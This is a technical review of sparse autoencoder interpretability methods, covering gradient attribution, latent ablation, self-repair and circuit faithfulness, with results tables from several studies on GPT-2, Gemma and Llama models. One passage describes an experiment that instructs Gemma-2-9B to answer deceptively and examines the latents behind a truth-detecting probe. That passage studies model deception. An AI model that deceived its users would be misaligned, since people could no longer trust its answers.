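Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ran the most direct test for SAE latents in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They used four models, with one public SAE for each, and eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. For each prompt, they removed one latent at a time and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with the gradient estimate.

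| Model | Estimates with the correct sign | Correlation with the measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 92% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.97 |

The attributions nearly always had the right sign, but on the Gemma models their size was much less reliable. Mass counts and effective numbers depend on size, so a concentration score computed from attributions on Gemma could differ noticeably from one computed from ablations. Guo and colleagues did not compare such scores.

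They also steered the models with one latent at a time. For very small steps, the attribution matched the measured response almost exactly. When the step was as large as the latent's highest activation on the test prompts, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of latents, depending on the model. At five times that step, this was true of 65–74%. Attribution therefore predicts the effect of strong steering poorly, even when it predicts the effect of ablation well.

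A latent's average attribution over prompts can differ from its average activation times its average slope. Suppose a latent fires on one prompt in ten, with an activation of 10, and the output responds to it only on that prompt, with a slope of 1. Its average attribution is 1, but multiplying its average activation (1) by its average slope (0.1) gives only 0.1. For 17–52% of the latents tested in real dictionaries, the part of the attribution that this product leaves out was larger than the part it includes.

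Gradients don't work for some outputs, including a common measure of an ablation's overall effect, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original and ablated predictions. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero. As Elimadi points out, every latent's attribution is then zero, however much removing it would change the predictions.

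Attribution is good enough for shortlisting latents and finding the sign of each one's effect, provided that the output is something like a log-probability and the change is no larger than the latent's normal activation. A claim that a certain number of latents carry 90% of an effect also needs ablations. These should include some low-ranked latents, because attribution underrates saturated latents and ablating only the top-ranked ones would miss them.

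### Strongly active latents are often not the influential ones

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested whether the most active latents are the ones that matter for an answer. They gave the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model short passages with questions and kept only the questions it answered correctly. Their method, GradSAE, ranks latents by activation times gradient, averaged over the prompt's tokens, while the baseline uses average activation alone. They then set the top latents in each ranking to zero on every token.

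| Latents removed | Still correct, ranked by activation | Still correct, ranked by GradSAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 92% | 51% |
| 20 | 85% | 39% |
| About 51 | 53% | 31% |

Removing ten latents chosen by GradSAE reduced the model's accuracy about as much as removing 51 chosen by activation. Removing those ten lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points, and removing about 41 more lowered it by only another 20. The difference between the two rankings was larger for dictionaries from later layers of the model.

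Only 18% of the 51 most active latents, or about nine, were also among GradSAE's top 51. This overlap is still probably well above chance, which would make activation a weak guide to influence rather than a misleading one. It would be below chance if both rankings covered only the same 103 or so active latents, because two random halves of one set share about 50% of their members. But then the bottom halves would also overlap by about 18%, and Shu and colleagues found only 0.3% there. The rankings must therefore draw on a much larger pool, presumably because different latents fire on different tokens of the passage.

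The most active latents mainly reflect the text the model is reading, most of which is irrelevant to any particular answer. When the researchers changed the question but kept the passage, 90% of the top latents by activation stayed the same, compared with 50% of GradSAE's top latents.

Other ways of finding latents rely on correlation. A researcher might look for latents that fire more on prompts the model answers confidently, then try to control the model with them. Guo and colleagues prove that such evidence generally can't determine a latent's effect, however many prompts it covers. In a simple version of their argument, two latents always have the same activation, and the model's output depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first doesn't affect it. The data would be the same if the model used only the first. A gradient distinguishes the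 two cases because it depends on how the model responds to a change that never occurs in the data.

Guo and colleagues regressed the output on how strongly each latent's direction was present at the final token. Among the latents with the largest regression coefficients, the typical coefficient was more than a hundred times the response to a small steering step. In one example, picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the latent that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, but removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second removal changed the activations much less.

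Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a gradient is not enough by itself either. They studied a linear probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked latents once by how closely their directions align with the probe, and once by the average absolute gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

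The researchers then removed 16 latents at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- |
| Learned selection using probe alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The latents with the highest gradients did no better than those most aligned with the probe, but the gradient ranking leaves out activation. A latent can have a steep gradient but rarely fire, and removing it has no effect when it isn't firing. The gradient ranking was almost unrelated to activation (a correlation of 0.07), and the best selection in the table is the only one that uses activation directly. Tiwari and colleagues did not test activation times gradient, so the table doesn't show how well attribution itself would have done.

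Removing more latents did not always flip more answers. When latents that ranked high on both lists were removed, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 latents, then fell to 10% at 126, because the last ones removed pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Ranking latents by the absolute size of their effect misses this cancellation because it ignores the effect's direction.

### Two models with the same L0

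Elimadi counted how many latents account for the attribution on a whole task in two versions of GPT-2 small whose dictionaries have the same L0. Both models started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same billion tokens. The standard version trained normally. The adversarially trained version took half of its loss from inputs whose token embeddings an attack had shifted in a direction that made the predictions worse. Each shift was at most 10% of the average embedding's length.

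The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Both models chose the right name more than 99% of the time. Elimadi trained a BatchTopK dictionary of 12,288 latents on the same layer of each model, with an average L0 of 32. The output was the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The reference prompts had the two names swapped. Each latent's attribution is its change in activation between the two prompts times the gradient. These products are summed over the three name positions and the final token, then averaged over prompts.

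| | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average L0 | 32 | 32 |
| Latents active at the task positions | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Latents carrying 50% of attribution | 48 | 43 |
| Latents carrying 80% | 193 | 163 |
| Latents carrying 90% | 343 | 276 |

Elimadi set L0 to the same value for both models, so it can't distinguish them. Yet the adversarially trained model used 26% fewer latents on the task. It used fewer with all three pairs of dictionaries, which were trained from different random seeds.

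Attribution is spread very unevenly across latents in both models. In the standard model, 48 of the 1,612 latents account for half of it, whereas it would take 806 if all mattered equally. The mass counts also limit the effective number of latents, (L1/L2)², to about 170 for the standard model and 150 for the other. These limits assume attribution is spread evenly within each band of the table, which gives the highest value the counts allow.

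Attribution in the adversarially trained model is more concentrated by count but slightly less concentrated by share. Reaching 90% of the attribution takes 276 latents, compared with 343 in the standard model, but those make up 23% of its active latents, compared with 21%. Elimadi argues that the count matters more because a person has to inspect individual latents. That is right for the work of reading an explanation, but the count is lower mostly because the adversarially trained model has fewer active latents, rather than because attribution is more unequal among them.

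The difference between the models is also smaller among the latents with the largest effect on the answer. The adversarially trained model has 26% fewer active latents overall, but only 20% fewer among those that make up 90% of the attribution and 10% fewer among those that make up 50%. Most of the latents that are no longer active had little effect on the answer.

These numbers are computed across prompts, so none of them is the length of an explanation for one prompt. With an L0 of 32, a single prompt has roughly 128 active latents across the four positions. The table's count of 343 is larger because different names activate different latents. Averaging signed attributions over prompts also lets a latent's positive and negative effects cancel, so the counts may leave out some latents that matter on individual prompts.

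Elimadi also removed the 100 latents with the highest attribution one at a time and measured the KL divergence over all next tokens. The median effect was about the same in both models. The mean was lower in the adversarially trained model for two of the three seeds and higher for the third. KL divergence measures the effect on all the model's predictions rather than on the choice between two names, so these results neither contradict nor confirm the attribution counts.

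### Fewer latents but not always a smaller circuit

If fewer latents carry the attribution, the computation behind the answer might be simpler too. Elimadi tested this by looking for circuits in the two models. A circuit here is a subset of the 32,491 connections between attention heads and MLP layers, the two main kinds of component in the model. Elimadi scored each connection with integrated gradients, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced the rest with their values from the swapped-name prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains, so 100% means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

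| Faithfulness required | Connections, standard model | Connections, adversarially trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with fewer attributed latents needed more connections at 70%, the same number at 80% and 85%, and far fewer above 85%. Elimadi treats only the results at 85% and above as circuits, because smaller sets reproduce the behavior too poorly.

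The adversarially trained model's advantage at 90% and 95% is less certain than it looks in the table. Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, most of them about twice the one before. The standard model had already reached 89% at 2,000 connections, so its fourfold disadvantage at 90% depends on one percentage point. The adversarially trained model reached 97% at 2,000 connections but fell back to 92% at 4,000. If a circuit has to stay above 95% as it grows, that model needs 8,000 connections and the standard one needs 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

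The result went in the same direction for three other adversarially trained models and for a second pair trained on different text. But Elimadi ran the circuit search only once per model, on 200 prompts, and compared all four models adversarially trained on the original text with the same standard model.

The middle of the table is the best evidence on whether attributed latents predict circuit size. Across seven models that differed in the strength of adversarial training, the number of latents active on the task fell from about 1,600 to 1,180. At 85% faithfulness, six of the seven needed 1,000 connections and the other needed 2,000, so the latent count did not predict circuit size at that level. The count also covers only one layer, while the circuit runs through the whole model.

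### Concentration across outputs from the weights alone

The attributions above each concern one output. To see how widely a single latent's effect spreads over the vocabulary, Liu and Deng multiply the latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final activation vector into a score for each token. The result shows which tokens the latent directly promotes or suppresses. The method uses only the model's weights, so it requires no text or gradients.

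Several of the 23 statistics they consider measure how concentrated this list is, including top-k mass, the Gini coefficient and entropy. Top-k mass is the share of all positive scores that goes to the k highest-scoring tokens. The Gini coefficient and entropy measure how unequal the scores are among those k tokens only. Entropy is calculated after a softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

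An invented example with k = 10 shows how these three differ. Latent P has a score of 5 on each of ten tokens and zero on all others. Latent Q has a score of 14 on one token and 4 on each of nine others. Latent R has the same top ten as P but also has a score of 0.1 on each of 10,000 other tokens.

| Latent | Top-10 mass | Gini coefficient | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 100% | 0 | 2.30 |
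| Q | 100% | 0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| R | 5% | 0 | 2.30 |

The Gini coefficient and the entropy depend only on the top ten, so only the mass distinguishes P from R. They are the only measures that distinguish P from Q, but they do so by very different amounts. The Gini coefficient rises modestly from 0 to 0.18, while the entropy falls from its maximum to almost zero because the softmax exaggerates differences between scores. A latent that promotes ten forms of the same word equally gets the worst possible entropy and Gini coefficient, although a person might find it very easy to interpret.

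Liu and Deng report that many of their statistics are highly correlated in a real dictionary. They keep only one measure of concentration, the entropy of the top 100 tokens, and combine it with two measures of whether the top ten tokens are related, one based on spelling and one on the model's token embeddings. About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 dictionaries pass all three tests, with the fewest in the middle layers.

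To check these predictions, Liu and Deng removed latents that passed and measured the change in the score of the token each one promotes most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02–0.13 for control latents. The comparison favors the latents that passed, because each was tested on the text that activates it most strongly, while a control only had to be active at the same position and have a direction of similar length. The large difference still shows that the weights can be used to identify tokens a latent affects.

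This method measures only the direct path from a latent to the output, so it misses any effect that passes through later layers. Liu and Deng also looked for latents whose directions strongly influence the attention patterns of the next layer's heads. The attention that such a latent was predicted to affect typically changed at least nine times as much when they removed the latent as when they removed a control. Such a latent may help produce "Paris" by directing attention to "France", even if it promotes no particular token.

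## Ablation: what changes when latents are removed singly or together

Ablation directly measures what changes when a latent is removed, which attribution only estimates. The result is exact for the removal performed, but there are several ways to remove a latent, and they can give very different results. The effects of removing latents one at a time don't generally add up to the effect of removing them together.

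### Choices in an ablation

Let S be the set of latents to remove and $r_i$ the reference value for latent i. The simplest procedure passes this vector to the later layers:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} (f_i - r_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

With one latent in S and a reference value of zero, this subtracts exactly what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

Setting a latent to zero is a natural way to ablate it when it is inactive on most tokens, because zero is its usual value. Zero is a less natural choice for a dense latent. For example, if a latent that tracks position always has an activation between 5 and 6, zeroing it puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Some of the damage may then come from the unfamiliar state rather than from the missing information. Resampling replaces the activation with its value on another prompt, which in this example changes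 it by at most 1.

The formula leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation vector. Many studies instead encode the vector, zero some latents and pass on the decoded result, which discards the error. The fair baseline for these studies is a model that runs on the full reconstruction. If the reconstruction alone lowers accuracy by 3 points and removing the latents lowers it by another 0.5, accuracy is 3.5 points below the unmodified model's, but only 0.5 of that drop comes from removing the latents.

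The effect of removing a latent also depends on where it is removed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied an image classifier that represents each picture as a 7×7 grid of activation vectors. Relative to the reconstruction, removing one of eight hand-picked latents at the location where it was most active lowered the score for the correct aircraft by 0.007 on average, while removing it at all 49 locations lowered the score by 0.098. The classifier averages the grid before its final layer, so a change at one location has little effect on the score. Neither removal changed the predicted aircraft, although blurring the part of the image around the latent's strongest location changed 22% of predictions.

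In a language model, zeroing a latent only on the last token leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, so later attention heads can still retrieve information from them.

The last choice is which latents to remove as a control. Removing random latents had almost no effect in Sharma's experiment, but a latent picked at random from a dictionary of 8,192 may well be inactive on a given image, and removing an inactive latent does nothing. A stricter control removes latents that are about as active as the ones being tested.

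### How widely one latent's effect spreads

Gao and colleagues computed ablation sparsity, their measure of concentration across outputs, for latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small:

1. Zero one active latent on one token and run the remaining layers.
2. Record how much every vocabulary token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) changes, at that position and the following ones, 16 positions in all.
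3. At each position, subtract the median change.
4. Join the results into one long list and compute (L1/L2)², divided by the length of the list.

Step 3 matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If five tokens change by −4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the effective number is 3.2. Subtracting the median leaves −3 and four zeros, so the effective number is 1, as it should be when only one token has changed relative to the others.

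Raw coordinates of the activation vector scored 60%, close to the 64% (2/π) that normally distributed random numbers would score. The average absolute value of such numbers is √(2/π) times their root mean square. The latents' effects were far more concentrated, at 10–14%, but sparse only by comparison. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the list has about 804,000 entries, and 10–14% corresponds to an effective number of roughly 80,000 to 113,000.

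The score also mixes how many tokens a latent affects with how long the effect lasts. A latent that randomly changes every token's score at only one position gets 4%, while one that changes the scores of only a tenth of the vocabulary at all 16 positions gets 6% and so looks less focused.

Up to the reversal at 512 active latents, where many latents fire on a large share of tokens, a lower L0 made the latents' firing easier to describe but their effects more diffuse. Gao and colleagues generated the descriptions automatically as token patterns. For each text that activates a latent, their method finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more, then checks which tokens in that ending it can replace with a wildcard. A good set of patterns matches only the texts on which the latent fires, and matches all of them. "Stop" would be a poor explanation for a latent that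 fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", because it also matches other uses of the word.

The synthetic experiments suggest a possible reason for the conflict. When too few latents can be active, each one has to represent several features, so removing it disturbs several outputs. A higher L0 also includes weaker activations, which may not follow a short token pattern. Gao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

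One experiment combined the two measures, how easily latents can be explained and how focused their effects are. It replaced each latent's activation with the value predicted from its token patterns, decoded the result and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted text. Larger dictionaries with fewer active latents did best. By this test, easier explanations mattered more than more focused effects. But the patterns capture only very simple regularities, so better explanations might change the ranking.

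### Different effects on different prompts

Ablation sparsity does not measure whether a latent affects the same tokens each time. A latent that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt might promote "apple" on one prompt and "river" on another, even if each effect is concentrated entirely on one token.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this by removing the same latent on many prompts. Let $\Delta_i$ be the list of logit changes on prompt i. Their simplest measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of n prompts:

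$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

C is 1 if the effect always has the same direction. For the copying latent, it is about 0. A low value has several possible causes, so there were also tests of whether the effects flip sign, fall into groups or stay within a few directions.

These tests covered three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Few latents had one consistent effect. Latents involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that stayed within a few directions, while those involved in copying or following rules from the prompt mostly had scattered effects. So for many latents, a list of the tokens affected in one prompt may not hold for another.

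### Latents against other changes of the same size

Any large enough change to the activations does some harm, so damage from an ablation doesn't prove that the latent's direction is special. For this reason, Jack Lindsey compared zeroing or doubling a latent with other changes of the same length to the activation vector in the test from Anthropic's April 2024 notes.

Random directions are a weak control. Suppose activations vary mostly within 100 of 1,000 dimensions. A random direction has on average only a tenth of its squared length in those 100, but a latent's direction lies mostly within them because training has fitted it to the activations. Removing the latent could therefore do more damage than a random change of the same length, even if the model did not use that particular direction. Lindsey added stronger baselines and more structured perturbations for this reason.

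On average, the latents had more influence than chance would predict, which is evidence that SAE directions, as a group, affect the model. But the average doesn't show how many of the latents active on a token have an effect.

### Why single removals can mislead

Two small examples show why we can't answer that by ablating latents one at a time and adding up the results. Latents a and b each have an activation of 1, and the reference value is zero.

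| Output | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Sum of the two | Effect of removing both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the output is the maximum of the two latents, either one is enough to produce it, so removing one changes nothing. Both are necessary when the output is their product, so removing either one eliminates the output, and each latent gets credit for all of it.

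Concentration scores based on single effects have the same errors. If a third latent c also has an activation of 1 and the output is max(a, b) + 0.1c, the single effects are 0, 0 and 0.1. The effective number is then 1, and c appears to account for the whole effect, but a and b together account for 91% of the output. If the output is ab + c instead, the single effects are all 1. The effective number is 3, and c seems to account for a third of the effect, although it supplies half of the output.

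Removing latents cumulatively gives effects that add up to the correct total, but each latent's credit depends on the order of removal. With the maximum, the latent removed second gets all the credit, and with the product, the one removed first does. Averaging over both orders gives each latent 0.5 in both cases. This average is called the Shapley value, from game theory, and the values always add up to the total effect. Fifty active latents have about 10¹⁵ subsets, which is too many to test, so researchers would have to sample orders or group the latents.

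### Redundancy and self-repair

The maximum is a simple model of redundancy, where another latent already supplies the same information. A single ablation can also understate a latent's effect because of self-repair, in which later parts of the model partly compensate for the removal.

The rescaling before the final scores, which Sun and colleagues found behind the effect of one pair of latents, can produce self-repair without a special backup mechanism. Suppose two perpendicular components of the activation vector have lengths 3 and 4, and both promote "Paris". The vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the components to 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to a score of 1.4 for "Paris". If we remove the first component, rescaling raises the second from 0.8 to 1. The score falls by 0.4 instead of the 0.6 that the first component contributed, so the second has made up a third of the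 loss without any change in how later layers behave.

Uneven repair distorts the measured concentration of effects. If two latents each contribute 1 unit directly, and the model compensates for 90% of the loss of one but none of the other, the measured effects are 0.1 and 1. The effective number falls from 2 to 1.2. To separate the direct effect from the repair, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding later components at their original values. This gives the latent's direct effect, and the difference between the two runs is the later components' response. The direct effect better shows how the model produced its answer, but someone who wants to change the answer by removing the latent needs the full effect.

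In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for redundancy among the simplest latents they could find, those tied to a single vocabulary token. They selected latents whose directions closely match one token's embedding, removed them one at a time, and measured the change in that token's score wherever the latent was active. The controls were other latents from the same dictionary with similar activation strength.

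The token's score fell significantly more than for the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and dictionary. But most of the effects were small. In Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of layers and 0.26 in the last. About half of the latents were tied to ordinary nouns, and removing one of these changed the score by more than 0.1 in only 13% of cases, compared with 58% for numbers and digits.

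Cho and colleagues then checked whether the activation vector still pointed to the token after the removal. They multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the layer were the model's last, and looked up the token's rank. They counted a latent as locally redundant if the rank stayed within about twice its original value.

| Dictionary and model | Locally redundant latents |
| --- | --- |
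| ReLU, GPT-2 small (one layer) | 27% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 62% |
| BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B | 68% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 71% |
| BatchTopK, Gemma 3 1B | 68% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 3 1B | 91% |
| Llama Scope, two 8B models | 96–98% |

Cho and colleagues call this measure "recovery", but it is taken before any later layer runs, so it can't detect self-repair. A high value could mean that other latents point to the same token, or that the removed latent contributed little. Cho and colleagues attribute the differences to how each family of dictionaries was trained, but their Llama Scope results come from different language models than the rest, so the model could be responsible. The comparison within Gemma 3 1B is cleaner because the model stays the same, and the choice of dictionary still changed the result from 68% to 91%.

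Some of their other measurements are compatible with self-repair. Removing a latent in an early layer disturbed the following layers 4–16 times as much in total as removing one in a late layer, yet late removals changed the final score of the latent's own token 13–30 times as much in Gemma 2 2B. Later layers may have undone much of the early damage. But an early removal also has more layers to disturb, and a latent that identifies a word early on may mainly help to predict other words, which the experiment would miss because it tracked only the score of the latent's own token.

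### Removing a set of latents

Removing a whole set of latents at once directly tests for redundancy, because none of them remain to compensate for the loss of the others. Three studies from 2026 did this and got very different results.

Hoang and colleagues used tasks that a model can solve only by following the prompt. In one, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words, such as "find" to any list containing "produce" and "smell". The model then sees a new list with one of these pairs among unrelated words and must give its label. The other tasks are copying a word that followed an earlier phrase, completing rules about made-up categories, and translating words after a few examples.

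For each task, the latents chosen for removal were those active on the final token in at least 90% of examples, both overall and within nearly every group of prompts. These latents were removed together on that token only, and the reconstruction error was kept. The test used only examples that Gemma 2 2B normally gets right, so accuracy started at 100%. As controls, 20 other sets of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength, were also removed.

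Each cell below gives the number of latents removed and the accuracy afterwards, with the average for the control sets in brackets.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word labels | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rules | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
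| Translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing the selected latents did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 cases. In the most striking case, removing nine of about 65,000 latents left the model with 18.4% accuracy on the word-label task. This is strong evidence that a small set of latents can be necessary for a behavior. It doesn't show that each of the nine is necessary, or that the nine would be sufficient if all the others were removed.

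The controls match the selected latents' individual activations but may not match the size of the total change, which also depends on how the directions combine. Nine perpendicular contributions of length 1 add up to a vector of length 3, while nine that point the same way add up to length 9. If the selected latents have more similar directions than the controls, removing them takes away a larger part of the activation vector. Matching the length of the total change, as Lindsey did for single latents, would control for this.

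Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, seems to show the opposite. Munigety used the same task as Elimadi, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Munigety trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small and found latents that fire strongly when a particular name is the right answer. The table shows what happened as Munigety removed more of these latents from the final token. The margin is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one.

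| Latents removed | Average margin | Right name preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. But the first ten latents belong to ten different names, so at most one of them is the latent for the right answer on any one prompt. Removing that latent lowered the margin by about 0.65 on average, with almost no effect on prompts with other answers. If the 16 names in the experiment are equally common as answers, removing ten latents affects ten prompts in sixteen, so the average drop should be 0.41, close to the measured 0.39. The experiment therefore comes close to removing one relevant latent at a time, and it can't show what would happen if all the latents that favor "Mary" were removed together.

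No single name latent carries most of the preference, since 0.65 is less than a fifth of the original margin. The rest could come from other latents in the same layer or from attention heads in later layers, which can still copy the name from earlier in the sentence. The experiment had no matched controls.

The effect of these latents also depended on the prompts' wording. When Munigety rephrased the prompts as "it was John who handed a drink to", the ten latents still fired almost as strongly, but removing one lowered the margin by only 0.42, compared with 0.89 for the original wording in the same set of tests. For the latent tied to "Sid", the drop shrank from 0.85 to 0.08.

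The third study, Rodrigues and Kang's *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), examined a different kind of model, a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. They compared the damage from removing the 50 most active latents in a dictionary of 2,048 with the damage from removing 50 random ones.

| Task and measure | 50 most active | 50 random |
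| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.6 points | −3.4 points |
| Mazes, valid paths | −3.0 points | −3.4 points |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), correct colors | +1.3 points | +1.3 points |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the model spreads its computation widely instead of relying on a few important latents.

Reconstruction error is another possible explanation. They passed on the decoded vector and compared the results with the unmodified model, so both columns include any damage from the reconstruction itself. In the dictionary they describe in detail, 1,799 of the 2,048 latents never fire or fire less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 from the whole dictionary would contain about 44 of these, and removing them would change very little. Such a set would be unlikely to matter as much as the 50 most active latents.

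A second version of the Sudoku model, trained with a fuller gradient calculation, makes this explanation more plausible. Its accuracy fell by 29.64 points without the most active latents and by 29.63 without the random ones. A shared cause would explain such a close match more easily than two different sets of latents being equally important. Running the model on the full reconstruction, with no latents removed, would test this.

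Reconstruction error alone can't explain all of these results, because it would not vary with the size of the set. Removing the 16 most active latents did more damage than removing 16 random ones, 3.1 points against 2.1. Removing 32 of either kind did about 12 points of damage, far more than removing 50 or 64.

### What may account for the differences

The number of latents a study removes is a poor guide to how much relevant information it removes. In the word-label task, nearly all of the nine latents were active on nearly every prompt, whereas on any given prompt, most of Munigety's fifteen were irrelevant. It would be more useful to report how many of the removed latents are active on each prompt and their share of the attribution.

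The studies also chose latents differently. Hoang and colleagues looked for latents that are active whatever the answer is, which favors those involved in carrying out the task. Munigety's latents each represent one possible answer. Rodrigues and Kang ranked latents by activation, which Shu and colleagues had found to be a weak guide to influence in a language model. Rodrigues and Kang suggest ranking by attribution instead, which might have separated the important latents from the random ones.

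The definitions of a correct answer differ too. The model in Hoang and colleagues' experiments had to rank the right token above the entire vocabulary, so a small loss could put another token first. Munigety's model only had to score the right name above one wrong name, and it did so by a large margin. If that margin falls from 3.7 to 3.0 on every prompt, accuracy on the two-name test might not change, even though the removal had a clear effect. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare the importance of latents across tasks. The change in the score or log-probability of the right answer is better, since it also captures damage that doesn't change the answer.

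The effect of removing latents depends heavily on the dictionary. On the word-label task, with the same language model, layer and examples, removing 25 latents from the ReLU dictionary left 76.5% accuracy, while removing nine from the TopK dictionary left 18.4%. The ReLU dictionary may spread the same information over more latents, including many that were not selected because they are active on fewer than 90% of examples. The number of latents a behavior appears to depend on is therefore partly a result of which dictionary is used.

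This can hold even for two dictionaries with the same design. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs on the same layer of an image model, changing only the random starting point, and repeated this in three settings. Li paired each sampled latent with a latent in another SAE, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then removed each member of a pair separately and compared the changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the model's output:

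$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so a second effect with the right direction but half the size just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs, so the passes are not due to chance. Two latents can point in similar directions but fire on different parts of the image, so removing them may change the output differently. Comparing what the two latents add at their own layer was enough to predict the outcome for at least 98.7% of pairs, which suggests that most disagreements start in the dictionaries rather than in later layers.

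These pass rates are for one-to-one pairs in image models, so they don't show how often this happens in language models. One SAE may also use three latents to represent what another represents with one. No single pair will match in that case, but removing the three together could have the same effect as removing the one. This is why Li also tested replacements made of several latents.

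## Circuit recovery: how many latents are enough to reproduce a behaviour

Removing latents shows what a behavior depends on. Researchers can also keep a few latents, replace all the others, and see whether the model still does the task. If three of the fifty active latents are enough to produce "Paris", someone trying to explain that answer can start with those three.

### Keeping the top k units

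To find a circuit, researchers rank the units (latents, neurons or connections) by attribution, keep the k highest, and set the rest to reference values, usually averages over a dataset. They then compute the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The output m could be the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one. m(M) is its average in the full model, m(C) is its average with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is its average with every unit replaced. Plotting F against k gives a faithfulness curve. If the curve reaches 90% at a small k, a few units are enough to reproduce most of the effect. Elimadi's circuit sizes came from a curve like this, with connections as the units.

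If the output were linear in the latents, the curve would be a running total of their signed effects. Dictionary A's three largest latents would give a faithfulness of 90%, which agrees with its mass count. The three latents that changed the score for "Paris" by +60, −55 and +5 would give 600% with one latent, 50% with two and 100% with all three. A faithfulness of 100% at one value of k therefore doesn't prove that the circuit is complete.

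A latent can be sufficient without being necessary, like either latent in the max(a, b) example, or necessary without being sufficient, like either latent in the a × b example. Researchers therefore also measure completeness, which is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit and should be close to zero. In the max example, the circuit containing only a has a faithfulness of 100%, but its completeness score is also 100% because b serves as a backup. Self-repair can also raise this score.

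As with attribution, the result depends on the choice of reference values. If they are averages over prompts that all ask for a capital city, they may already encode that the answer is a capital, so the circuit only has to determine which one.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues introduced circuits made of SAE latents. They attached SAEs to the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the activation vector passed between layers in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The models had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Each unit of a circuit was one latent at one token position.

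| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units in a latent circuit that reproduces most of the behavior | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that reproduce half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Units in the circuit the researchers interpreted | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 21% | 21% |

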